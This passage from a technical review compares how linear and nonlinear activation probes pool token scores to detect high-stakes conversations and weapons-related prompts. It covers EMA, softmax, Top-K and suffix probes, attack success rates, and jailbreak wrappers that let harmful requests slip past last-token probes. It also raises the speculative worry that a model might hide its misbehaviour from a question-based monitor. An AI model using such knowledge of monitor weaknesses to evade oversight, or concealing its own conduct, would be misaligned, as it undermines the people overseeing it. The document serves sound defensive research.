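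McKenzie and colleagues suggest that mean, softmax and attention pooling did best because the stakes often depend on every token in the conversation, and only these three rules use them all. This is plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish it from several other explanations.

A last-token probe has indirect access to the whole conversation, so its poor results show only that a linear readout trained on the synthetic texts could not find an equally good summary at the last token. One reason may be that the last token plays a different role in training and testing. The synthetic texts are single messages, while many test conversations have several turns and may end with the model's reply. An average over hundreds of tokens is less sensitive to this difference.

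The max probe could fail because no single token reveals the stakes, or because stray words trigger it in low-stakes texts. The second problem is worse in longer texts. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a misleadingly high score. A text of 99 tokens, the average in the synthetic data, then has a 9% chance of containing at least one such token. At 804 tokens, the average in ToolACE, the chance is 55%. A max probe could therefore do well on the synthetic texts and badly on longer ones, even if every high-stakes text contained a word that revealed the stakes.

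Rolling means are less sensitive to stray words, so their lagging too is some evidence that context matters. But this rule also works differently on short and long texts. More than a third of the synthetic texts are only about 20 words long, so a 40-token window would cover most or all of the message, making the rule close to an ordinary mean. On a conversation of 800 tokens, it takes the highest of 761 averages.

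Max and max of rolling means nearly matched the leading rules only on MTS Dialog, the set of conversations between doctors and patients. McKenzie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that specific words determine the stakes in those conversations. If they are right, detecting high stakes requires reading the whole conversation only on some datasets.

Medical vocabulary alone can't explain the exception, because MT Samples is also medical and the researchers report no similar result for it. The texts in MT Samples are more than twice as long as those in the exceptional dataset, which would give a max probe more chances to go wrong. But length alone doesn't explain the exception either, since the texts in Anthropic HH-RLHF, Mental Health and Aya Redteaming are even shorter.

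The result may also be partly due to chance. MTS Dialog has only 86 test texts, 43 of each kind, so an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.035. On the development split, which has 274 texts, the standard error is about 0.02. The difference between two probes is less noisy, because they tend to make mistakes on the same texts, but a gap of a few hundredths could still easily appear or disappear with another sample of dialogues. The error bars in the paper reflect only the variation between three training runs. In later tests on smaller models, He and colleagues found that rules covering the whole text did better on these dialogues than rules that pick out short windows, which also counts against the idea that a few words determine whether these dialogues are high-stakes.

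A more direct test would be to delete the highest-scoring tokens from each text and rescore the rest with the mean probe. The AUROC should fall sharply if the evidence is concentrated in a few words, and hardly change if it is spread across the conversation. This test would require recomputing the activations from the shortened text, since the original ones could still contain information from the deleted words.

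### Labels, layer and the missing nonlinear readout

GPT-4o labelled the training and test texts, so the AUROC measures how well a probe reproduces GPT-4o's labels of high stakes. The human check partly supports these labels. Two people agreed with each other on 78% of the texts in the sample, and with GPT-4o on 87%. On Aya Redteaming, where judgements often depend on cultural knowledge, the figures were only 58% and 75%.

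All six probes used the same labels, so random labelling errors should not favour one pooling rule, but a systematic bias could. For instance, if GPT-4o tends to label texts high-stakes because they contain alarming words, its labels would suit a max probe better than a careful human's would. The researchers removed ambiguous texts from the test sets, which probably makes detection look easier than it would be in ordinary traffic.

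The texts were at most about 4,000 tokens long, and most were far shorter. High stakes are often a property of the whole situation, as when a patient describes a serious illness, so many tokens may contain some evidence. The mean did well on these texts, but this doesn't show how well it would detect a short harmful request inside a very long document, where averaging would dilute the evidence much more.

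The choice of layer could have affected the ranking. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation on the synthetic data, repeatedly training an early probe design on four-fifths of the texts and testing it on the rest. In a later run with mean probes, layer 30 performed best, so layer 31 should suit the mean well. Other rules may work best at different layers. The last token, for example, might hold a more complete summary of the conversation in later layers.

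Even with linear readouts, attention's small lead over the mean could come partly from combining features within a token, as well as from choosing better tokens. In Huben and Morris's construction, an attention head can compute a nonlinear function of one token if the text also contains neutral tokens. The chat template, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation, could supply these. McKenzie and colleagues included template tokens in their pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* excluded them, and there template tokens made up 53% of a training text from this dataset.

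Even with both benefits, attention did little better than mean pooling on these datasets. An MLP might have helped more, alone or with learned pooling, but the experiment cannot show whether it would.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) later compared an MLP probe with attention, softmax and mean-pooled linear probes on four of the six datasets, using activations from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Each probe was part of a cascade, in which the probe scores every text and a larger model rescores some of them. Attention gave the best overall results. But a second probe determines which texts the larger model rescores, so the cascade's performance does not depend only on how well the first probe detects high stakes.

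## One linear probe for bioweapon prompts, scored by its average and by its peak

McKenzie and colleagues trained a separate readout for each pooling rule, so their probes differed in both their weights and how they combined token scores. Cunningham and colleagues instead trained one linear probe to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They scored it both by the average of its token scores over the whole prompt and by the peak of an exponential moving average (EMA) of those scores. The two versions share every weight, so random variation in training cannot explain a gap between them.

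Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published the study, which was mainly about the cost of monitoring, in June 2025. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen what people send to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, so the researchers wanted monitors that reuse computation the main model already does.

### Prompts and baselines

Claude 3.5 models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building bioweapons. The models followed a written constitution that sets out permitted and restricted content. The researchers then varied the form of the prompts, for instance by translating them. All the monitors judge only the prompt, before the main model answers.

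The harmful test prompts consist of about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, altered partly in ways that did not occur in training, and another 2,500 prompts from outside testers who were attacking a different safeguard. Each of the testers' prompts had drawn a harmful response. The harmless prompts include OR-bench, a benchmark with many borderline prompts that only seem harmful, so Cunningham and colleagues expect more false alarms on it than on ordinary traffic. They measure performance by log-space AUROC over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

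The probes were compared with dedicated classifiers trained from four smaller models in the same family as the main model, Claude 3 Sonnet. These classifiers use about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the main model. The compute figures given for the probes are only illustrative, because the true figures depend on confidential details of the model.

### The moving average, step by step

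The EMA probe passes each token score through a sigmoid before averaging. With smoothing 0.5, each new average is half the current result plus half the previous average, starting from 0, and the peak is the prompt's score. Here is the calculation for an invented prompt of six tokens:

| Token | Raw score | After the sigmoid | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
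| 3 | +3 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 4 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The prompt scores 0.78, the peak of its running average, which comes at the fourth token. The third token has the highest raw score, but by the fourth, three high scores in a row have raised the average. The mean of the raw scores is 0. If 994 more tokens follow, each with a raw score of −2, the mean falls to −1.99, while the peak stays at 0.78.

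With this smoothing, the average depends mostly on the last few tokens. The newest token has half the weight, the one before it has a quarter, and the last five together have 97%. Against a background of 0.12, a single token with a score close to 1 raises the average to 0.56, two in a row raise it to 0.78, and three to 0.89. The rule is therefore close to taking the maximum, but it gives a somewhat higher result when high scores come together.

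Cunningham et al. chose 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments. He et al. later tried values from 0.1 to 0.7 on two other kinds of linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B, and detection got steadily worse as the value rose. At 0.1, the last five tokens carry only 41% of the weight, so the average responds to longer passages. But He et al. had trained those probes on averages over 16 tokens, for much longer exchanges, so their result doesn't show that 0.5 was wrong for the Anthropic probe.

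### What the sigmoid changes

The sigmoid has no fitted parameters and never changes which of two tokens scores higher. It cannot combine features within a token, since it receives only the weighted sum that the linear readout has already computed. With plain max pooling it would leave the ranking of texts unchanged. With a moving average it can alter the ranking, because the rule adds token scores together before it takes the maximum. Suppose that every other token in two long prompts scores −2:

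| Prompt | Peak without the sigmoid | Peak with the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| One stray token at +20 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Three neighbouring tokens at +3 | 2.38 | 0.85 |

Without the sigmoid, the stray token ranks well above the run of three. The sigmoid reverses that order by capping what any single token can contribute. It also limits the effect of very negative scores, which could otherwise keep the average low just as a harmful passage begins.

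The sigmoid is almost a straight line between −1 and +1, so it changes little if the probe's scores mostly fall in that range. That may be the case here, because Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with a strong penalty on large weights.

The comparison therefore changes slightly more than the pooling rule, since the mean probe has no sigmoid on its token scores. The sigmoid alone seems unlikely to undo much of the dilution. For the invented prompt of 1,000 tokens, averaging the scores after the sigmoid gives 0.121. A harmless prompt in which every token scores −1.9 gets 0.130, so it still ranks higher. The sigmoid does not rise steeply enough, or late enough, to suppress ordinary tokens as ReLU(score − 5) did in the earlier example. A third version of the probe, with the sigmoid followed by a plain mean, would have shown how much the sigmoid contributes by itself.

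### From below the smallest classifier to above the second smallest

The table lists the main monitors from lowest to highest log-space AUROC. Those that share a row performed at about the same level.

| Monitor | Approximate cost, as a share of the main model's |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.1% |
| Smallest dedicated classifier | 0.6% |
| Second smallest | 2% |
| Linear probe, maximum of an EMA; suffix probe | 0.1%; 3% |
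| Third smallest | 9% |
| Largest of the four; main model with its last layer retrained | 25%; 4.25% |

The probe did worse than every dedicated classifier when scored by its average, but better than two of them when scored by its peak. Changing the scoring rule therefore improved detection by more than moving from the smallest classifier to the next smallest, which takes over three times as much computation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers might have done better with more training data, but that would not change the gap between the probe's two results.

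The result is more surprising because the probe was trained on one averaged activation per prompt, with no information about which tokens were harmful. This training did not guarantee that the probe's scores for single tokens would be useful, but they evidently picked out short harmful passages even though the average scores separated prompts poorly.

The training penalty on large weights may have exaggerated the gap. Cunningham and colleagues set it a hundred times higher for this probe than for probes on a single token. They chose the higher penalty for the EMA, because scores for individual tokens vary much more than averages do and a weaker penalty can cause numerical problems. A penalty chosen for the mean probe might have raised its score. The probe would have to improve a good deal to catch up, but the experiment doesn't rule that out.

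Dilution in long prompts probably explains the mean probe's weakness, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, though they do not break down the scores by prompt length. They also combine the results for the two kinds of harmful prompt, which could hide a difference between them. In earlier work at Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained bioweapon classifiers on synthetic prompts. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens worked best on synthetic test prompts, but reading only the last token worked best on prompts written by people. They were not sure why, but one possibility they raise is that the maximum gives the classifier many more features to overfit, including features that happen to accompany harmless prompts only in the synthetic data. The EMA probe avoids this kind of overfitting because it takes its maximum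 over finished scores and only at test time, but the pooling rule that works best on synthetic prompts still may not work best on real ones.

### Letting the model gather the evidence

The third probe in the study, the suffix probe, handles pooling differently. It appends a passage to the prompt asking the main model whether the preceding text contains harmful biological information. The passage ends just where the model would answer, and a linear probe reads the activation at that last token.

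With the suffix, the model processes the final tokens after the question, so its attention layers can gather the relevant evidence from anywhere in the prompt. The last token also has the same role in every text, which removes one likely weakness of McKenzie and colleagues' last-token probe.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested the same idea at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Adding the question improved a last-token probe, most clearly when training examples were scarce. They tentatively suggest that the model stores partial summaries at intermediate tokens, such as punctuation marks, and that the question makes it collect them at the end. They also tried averaging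 activations over the passage, after scaling each activation vector to the same length, but this did substantially worse than reading the last token. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging did better than reading the last token on high-stakes conversations, so neither method is reliably better.

In Cunningham and colleagues' test, the suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe. The suffix probe's readout is linear, but its advantage over the mean probe cannot be attributed to pooling alone. The main model's highly nonlinear layers process the question along with the prompt, and they can combine features as well as select tokens. The similar scores suggest that taking a simple peak recovered about as much useful evidence as adding the question did, though the two probes may catch different prompts.

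The suffix takes more compute because the main model has to process the extra tokens, which can also delay its answer. The difference matters most when the probe is only a first filter. If 5% of harmless prompts go on to a second classifier that uses as much compute as the main model, the two stages together use 5.1% of the main model's compute with the EMA probe and 8% with the suffix probe. In the study's two-stage tests, the EMA probe was the best first stage whenever the total had to stay below 5%.

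Tillman and Mossing raise a more speculative worry that asking a model about the text could prompt it to hide its own misbehaviour, if it were inclined to. A probe gives the model no such cue because it uses activations the model computes anyway.

### Nonlinear readouts, adaptive attacks and other models

The gain from EMA required no MLP and no further training. On these prompts, then, much of the signal that a plain linear probe missed was already in its token scores, but averaging them hid it. Cunningham and colleagues trained no MLP probe, so their study cannot show how much a nonlinear readout would have added, or how much its gain would overlap with the EMA's.

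They also tested a more flexible readout of the model's activations. They retrained a copy of the main model's last layer to complete the suffix with a verdict, and it performed about as well as the classifier with 25% compute overhead, well above both the EMA and the suffix probe. A linear readout with a better pooling rule can clearly be improved on. But retraining changed both the layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP, which transforms each token, so the test doesn't separate their effects. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

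Attackers who know about a probe could change the ranking. The testers whose prompts appear in the study did not know about these probes or have access to them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes may hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's later production system against human attackers. That system still used an EMA to score responses, but the attackers faced the whole system, not the probe alone.

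Scoring by the peak also has a weakness, because a harmless text's highest moving average can rise but never fall as the text gets longer. Kramár and colleagues found that the same rule raised many more false alarms on cyber prompts.

All the activations came from one family of models, but later results on other models suggest that the choice of test prompts matters at least as much as the choice of model. He and colleagues trained probes with several pooling rules to detect biological misuse in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. When the harmless texts were ordinary chatbot conversations, the mean probe's log-space AUROC was above 0.95. When harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology, it fell to 0.26, compared with 0.73 for softmax pooling. Averaging may work well for recognising a conversation's subject, which is enough to classify most cases in the easier test, but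 much less well for finding the part that makes a biological conversation harmful. The attention probe, which learns its token weights, reached only 0.32 on the harder set.

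## Linear probes that monitor a response as it is written

A monitor that scores a response while the model is writing it can stop the response partway through. The EMA probe for bioweapons judged only the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham et al. extended this kind of probe to the response, keeping the linear readout but changing how much each token counts in training. He et al., two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, changed the weighting again in April 2026. Neither method uses an MLP, so an MLP cannot explain their gains over earlier linear probes.

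### One label for an exchange that changes partway

An exchange is a user's prompt and the model's response. Each exchange has one label, but a streaming probe must give a score after every token, using only the text so far.

Suppose two exchanges open in exactly the same way. A student asks how vaccines work and the model explains. In one exchange the student then asks about homework, and in the other the student asks for help with a biological weapon. Each activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so the activations over the shared opening are identical in both exchanges. The probe must therefore assign the opening the same probability of harm, $p$, in both. If training applies the label of the exchange to every token, the two exchanges together contribute this loss at each token of the opening:

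$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$. More generally, if a share $r$ of the training exchanges that begin this way turn harmful, the best value is $p = r$.

A score of 0.5 is correct as a forecast of the final label but wrong as a judgement of the opening, where nothing harmful has happened yet. A monitor with a threshold below 0.5 would stop both students. The problem grows with the length of the opening, because most of the training signal then comes from tokens whose label describes something that happens later. A readout can fit those tokens by detecting subjects that often precede a harmful request instead of detecting harm.

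### Smoothing the scores and weighting the losses

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to training. The first replaces each token score $s_t$ with the mean of the latest 16:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}.$$

As with the max of rolling means, this makes it harder for a single stray token to determine the result. In use, the probe replaces the sliding mean with an EMA, which stores only one number between tokens instead of a buffer of recent scores. The researchers did not try the EMA in training.

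The second change is the softmax-weighted loss. Training computes a separate loss at each position from the 16th token on, then averages those losses with weights that favour high scores:

$$L = \sum_t a_t\,\ell(y, m_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{m_t/\phi}}{\sum_u e^{m_u/\phi}}.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The cross-entropy loss $\ell$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m_t})$ for a harmful label and $\ln(1+e^{m_t})$ for a harmless one. The temperature $\phi$ was 1.

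To illustrate the effect, suppose an exchange has 100 windows, of which 90 score −3 and 10 score +3. The table gives the training loss under each label.

| Label of the exchange | All windows weighted equally | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.75 | 0.11 |
| Harmless | 0.35 | 2.98 |

If the exchange is harmful, a streaming monitor should produce scores like these, low over a harmless opening and high once the harm begins. Equal weighting still gives them a large loss, because the 90 low scores don't match the label. Softmax weighting gives those 90 windows a total of about 2% of the weight, so the loss is small. If the exchange is harmless, the ten high windows are a false alarm, and softmax weighting gives them about 98% of the weight, while equal weighting gives them little.

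The weighting favours high scores because a monitor's two kinds of error have different consequences. A low score early in a harmful exchange does no harm if a high score follows in time, but a single high score in a harmless exchange stops the response. Weights based on the absolute value of the score would also emphasise confident low scores over the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, and training would then penalise those scores because the whole exchange is labelled harmful.

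Softmax pooling, as McKenzie and colleagues used it, averages the token scores and computes one loss from that average. The new method averages the losses instead, which trains the score at each position to be usable on its own.

Because the weights depend on the scores, training can push some scores the wrong way. In the harmless version of the invented exchange, raising the 90 low scores could reduce the loss slightly by drawing weight away from the ten high ones. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, later removed this effect by treating the weights as constants when computing gradients.

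### What each change contributed

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on activations from Claude Sonnet 4, using probabilities from a larger classifier as labels. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and who had not contributed to the training data. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produced a harmful response without triggering a flag.

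The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting had the highest attack success rate. Adding either one lowered the rate, and adding both lowered it further, to about 1.4% for the best probe. The paper shows the other results only as bars in a chart. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research roundup, interprets them as showing that removing either one roughly triples the rate, which would put it at around 4%.

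The experiment on bioweapon prompts changed only the scoring rule. In this one, the researchers always scored with an EMA and changed how they trained the probes. The probes therefore learned different weights, but the readout again had no extra parameters.

Window sizes around 16 worked best among those from 1 to 64. The researchers also tried two alternatives to the smoothed softmax loss, and both did worse. One used the highest probability reached so far, which resembles max pooling, and the other moved gradually from ordinary training to that maximum. The researchers suggest that the maximum is hard to train because the gradient passes through only one position.

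Another part of the 1.4% result comes from the number of layers the probe reads, not from pooling. The probe takes a weighted sum over the activations of all the model's layers, and versions that used only every second or every fourth layer let more attacks through. Each layer applies its own nonlinear processing, so a linear readout of many layers has more nonlinear features to combine. This could already provide some of the benefit that an MLP might bring.

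The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller of two dedicated classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The 0.05% refusal rate mentioned earlier is for the complete system, which combines the probe with a second classifier, and comes from a shadow deployment (a trial on real traffic).

The attack success rate probably overstates the protection somewhat. A flag anywhere in the response counted as a successful defence, even if the model had already written much of the harmful material. The threshold also came from ordinary conversations, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the dedicated classifiers did.

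### False alarms from technical words

He and colleagues trace such false alarms to the way training combines scores. Harmful exchanges about biology contain many names of pathogens and techniques. A readout can fit these examples quickly by giving those words high scores, and softmax weights or a hard maximum then let a few such words determine the result. The researchers point out that the false alarms persisted even though the earlier training data included many harmless scientific texts with the same kinds of words, which should have corrected this.

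In one of their examples, a user writing a science-fiction novel asks for believable names for invented diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". The probe with the softmax-weighted loss classifies the request as harmful.

### Top-K pooling and the variance penalty

Their first remedy, Top-K pooling, keeps the 16-token means but averages only the $K$ highest:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} m_t,$$

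where $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring windows. Training then applies one cross-entropy loss to $S$. The researchers used $K = 8$, which did better than 4 or 16. Their reasoning is that a harmful verdict now needs support from several windows instead of one.

That support need not come from different parts of the text, because the windows overlap. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, and each token belongs to 16 windows. If one token scores +15 and all others score −1, sixteen windows have a mean of 0, so the highest window and the average of the top eight are both 0. For the ten-token harmful passage in the earlier dilution example, the top-eight average is 3.32, compared with 3.38 for the highest window. For scoring a text, Top-K with these settings is therefore very close to taking the highest rolling mean.

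Top-K's advantage may come from training instead. In a long exchange, the softmax-weighted loss is also diluted. Suppose an exchange has 3,000 windows, of which 16 score 0 and the rest score −1, as might happen early in training. The softmax gives the 16 higher-scoring windows only 1.4% of the total weight, so the loss still applies the harmful label mostly to background text. Those 16 windows would have to score about 5.2 points above the rest to get half the weight. Top-K gives all the weight to the eight highest-scoring windows, however long the text is. The researchers do not test this explanation, but it would account for a large gain on long exchanges even if Top-K did little to require separate pieces of evidence.

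The second remedy is a penalty on the variance of the window scores. It first gives each window a weight $p_t = \sigma(m_t/2)$, so that high-scoring windows count for more, and then computes the weighted mean $\mu$ and the weighted variance $V$:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_t p_t m_t}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad V = \frac{\sum_t p_t (m_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

The full loss is

$$\ell(y, S) + 0.01\,(1-y)\,V,$$

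so the penalty applies only to harmless exchanges. If 16 of 1,000 windows score +3 and the rest score −3, the weighted variance is 2.28, about four times the ordinary variance. Training can lower it by bringing the high windows down towards the rest.

The penalty discourages high scores that stand out from the rest of a harmless text, wherever they occur. He et al. describe it as promoting evidence that forms a continuous span, but shuffling the windows would leave $V$ unchanged. Harmful exchanges are exempt because their evidence can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. When the researchers applied the penalty to harmful exchanges too, results on chemical weapons got worse for all three models they tested.

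### Results for three models

The researchers tested their probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For biological weapons, they used the easier and harder test sets described earlier. The easier set contrasts harmful exchanges from the January study with ordinary chatbot conversations. The table gives the log-space AUROC averaged over the two sets. The last row is a baseline that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini. It takes the highest attention-weighted average over short windows and is the only probe in the table with an MLP readout.

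| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K and variance penalty | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.846 |
| Top-K | 0.788 | 0.777 | 0.829 |
| Softmax-weighted loss and variance penalty | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.728 |
| Softmax-weighted loss | 0.654 | 0.609 | 0.705 |
| Windowed attention with an MLP | 0.565 | 0.552 | 0.732 |

Replacing the softmax-weighted loss with Top-K raised the score by 0.12 to 0.17. The two probes have the same linear readout, smoothing and number of weights, so the gain comes from how training combines the windows. The variance penalty added another 0.02 to 0.03.

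The paper's main result is a 35.55% gain in TPR at 1% FPR over strong streaming baselines. The paper also reports a 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC. This second gain is in percentage points, since the score for Llama rose from 0.6535 to 0.8215, and the 35.55% may be as well. In the same comparison, ordinary AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, so nearly all the improvement is at low false-positive rates.

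Most of the gain also comes from the harder test set. With Gemma, Top-K combined with the penalty scored 0.952 against ordinary conversations, barely above the softmax-weighted loss at 0.942. When all the conversations were about biology, Top-K with the penalty scored 0.740, while the published averages imply a score of 0.469 for the softmax-weighted loss. But plain softmax pooling, a much older method, reached 0.731 on that set, so the more elaborate method hardly improved on it for Gemma. The advantage over softmax pooling was clearer with Llama (0.683 versus 0.535) and Qwen3.

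For chemical weapons, Top-K alone beat the softmax-weighted loss by only 0.01 to 0.02. With Llama, this difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The complete method kept an advantage of about 0.03 in larger Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers also built a test for keyword errors. They combined 64 alarming biological terms with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues and questions about a word's origin, and kept the 448 prompts that a language model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main biological tests. The new method beat the softmax-weighted loss by 0.015 AUROC with Llama and 0.027 with Qwen3, but ranked second with both models. A fine-tuned language model lost about as much accuracy as the probes did, so a more powerful classifier does not necessarily avoid the error. Most of the probes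 also misclassified a conversation about strategy in *Plague Inc.*, a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

### Why pooling mattered more in some tests

He and colleagues also ran the standard linear probes with mean, softmax and attention pooling. The table shows their log-space AUROC, averaged over seven sets of harmless texts for chemical weapons and over the six high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues. Two rows of the published chemical results for Gemma appear to be mislabeled, so the table uses names inferred by matching the rows' averages to figures elsewhere in the paper.

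| Probe | Chemical: Llama | Chemical: Qwen3 | Chemical: Gemma | High-stakes: Llama | High-stakes: Qwen3 | High-stakes: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Linear, softmax | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Linear, attention | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MLP, windowed attention | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
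| Linear, softmax-weighted loss | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Linear, Top-K and variance penalty | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The MLP brought no visible advantage. With Llama and Gemma, the windowed probe did worse than ordinary linear attention on both kinds of data, and with Qwen3 it did slightly better on one and much worse on the other. The windowed probe also has a different pooling rule, so these results do not show that an MLP readout is useless. Training may also have hurt its performance. All the probes used the same learning rate, even though an MLP of width 100 that reads every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 13 million weights in its first layer. With Qwen3, the windowed probe scored 0.46 on the high-stakes Mental Health dataset, where every other probe scored above 0.72. That low score looks more like the result of a failed training run than of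 the design.

The three standard linear probes score within 0.04 of one another on the high-stakes data but almost 0.2 apart on the chemical weapons data. The researchers offer two reasons for the difference. First, the high-stakes texts average about 300 tokens and the weapons exchanges about 3,000, so finding the right passage helps less in the high-stakes texts. Second, the high-stakes labels rest on a broad definition that no domain experts checked, whereas the weapons labels follow detailed rules.

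Softmax pooling does worse relative to the mean as the high-stakes texts get longer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if length were the main reason. The table shows the log-space AUROC of softmax pooling minus that of the mean.

| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | Llama | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Redteaming | 23 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Mental Health | 170 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
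| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 276 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| MTS Dialog | 328 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| MT Samples | 785 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| ToolACE | 804 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.13 |

The averages are nearly tied because differences between the datasets cancel out. For all three models, softmax pooling did better on the three datasets with the shortest texts and worse on the two with the longest. This fits the earlier suggestion that evidence of high stakes is often spread through the whole text, while stray words cause more trouble in longer texts.

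Pooling can also have a large effect on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a linear probe on texts of at most 512 tokens from 20 domains. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.952 on the last token, 0.885 with max pooling and 0.853 with the mean of all tokens. Averaging only the response tokens raised it to 0.932, so most of the loss from averaging came from including tokens outside the response.

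Inconsistent labels probably explain some of the low scores, but they explain the ties between probes less convincingly. All the probes did worst on Aya Redteaming, where human raters had agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 75% of the time, although those texts are also the shortest. A fine-tuned Llama classifier averaged 0.74 on the high-stakes data, while the best probe for that model reached 0.70. A stronger classifier could not have scored higher if the labels were too inconsistent to allow it, so they evidently contain information that none of these probes extracts, whatever the pooling rule.

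In the chemical comparison, the harmful texts come from people trying to get past a safeguard, while many of the harmless ones are single exam questions. If the harmful texts are much longer, as seems likely, averaging dilutes the evidence in them but barely affects the harmless ones. This is close to the worst case for a mean probe, which might do better on ordinary traffic.

In some of these tests, the source of the activations mattered as much as the pooling rule. Most probes read the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs. On chemical weapons, the Top-K probe scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher when it read the outputs of the model's own MLP layers instead, several times the gain from Top-K itself. The readout was still linear. The researchers chose the activation type for each domain by its performance and used it for all the probes, which could favour whichever method they had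 in mind when choosing.

### Labels for parts of a conversation

Labelling smaller pieces of text deals with misleading labels more directly. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI did this for cyber misuse. They used a language model to divide long conversations between users and AI agents into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation. The model labelled more than a million chunks as harmful or harmless and left uncertain ones unlabelled. They applied the softmax-weighted loss within each labelled chunk during training, so a harmless opening kept its harmless label whatever came later.

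In three matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels located harmful requests and responses better than probes trained on one label per conversation, but the latter were better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. Coarse labels therefore seem to hurt a probe less when it only classifies finished texts than when it has to trigger an intervention at the right moment.

The main probes in this study all apply a small nonlinear layer to each activation, then process the results differently. One scores each token separately, one uses attention, and the main design, ICP, uses a small recurrent network that carries a summary of the conversation from token to token. ICP and the probe that scores tokens separately performed about equally when trained on 10,000 chunks. ICP became better at locating harm with more data, but it classified whole conversations only about as well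 as the other leading designs.

The ranking changed again on other data. On single requests about cyberattacks, the AUROCs were 0.962 for the recurrent probe, 0.956 for the attention probe and 0.955 for the probe without memory, all within about one standard error. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some extremely long, the attention probe raised false alarms in 1.62% of sessions, compared with 0.65% for the probe without memory and 0.56% for the recurrent probe. Alfano and colleagues did not train a linear version of any of these probes, so their results show how the treatment of earlier tokens matters with a nonlinear readout, but not how much the nonlinear layer contributed.

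## Jailbreak prompts that probes on the final token miss

A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt can miss a harmful request because the readout fails to detect the evidence in that token's activation, or because the evidence is at earlier tokens. In *Before the Last Token*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Doda (2026) tried to tell these causes apart using jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role play, disguised wording or other instructions meant to make the model comply.

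### The same requests with and without a wrapper

The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safeguard that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*. In the version Doda studied, a probe reads the last prompt token before the model starts to answer. If the probe's score exceeds 0.5, a modified output layer steers the model towards a refusal. That layer stays off if the probe misses a harmful request.

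Doda used the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained equivalents for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The training prompts were harmful and harmless requests without jailbreaks. The harmful test requests came from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of harm. Doda tested them as written and inside jailbreak templates, which gave 900 wrapped prompts. The harmless test prompts were questions from XSTest that only sound dangerous. The table shows the share of each set that the probes flagged.

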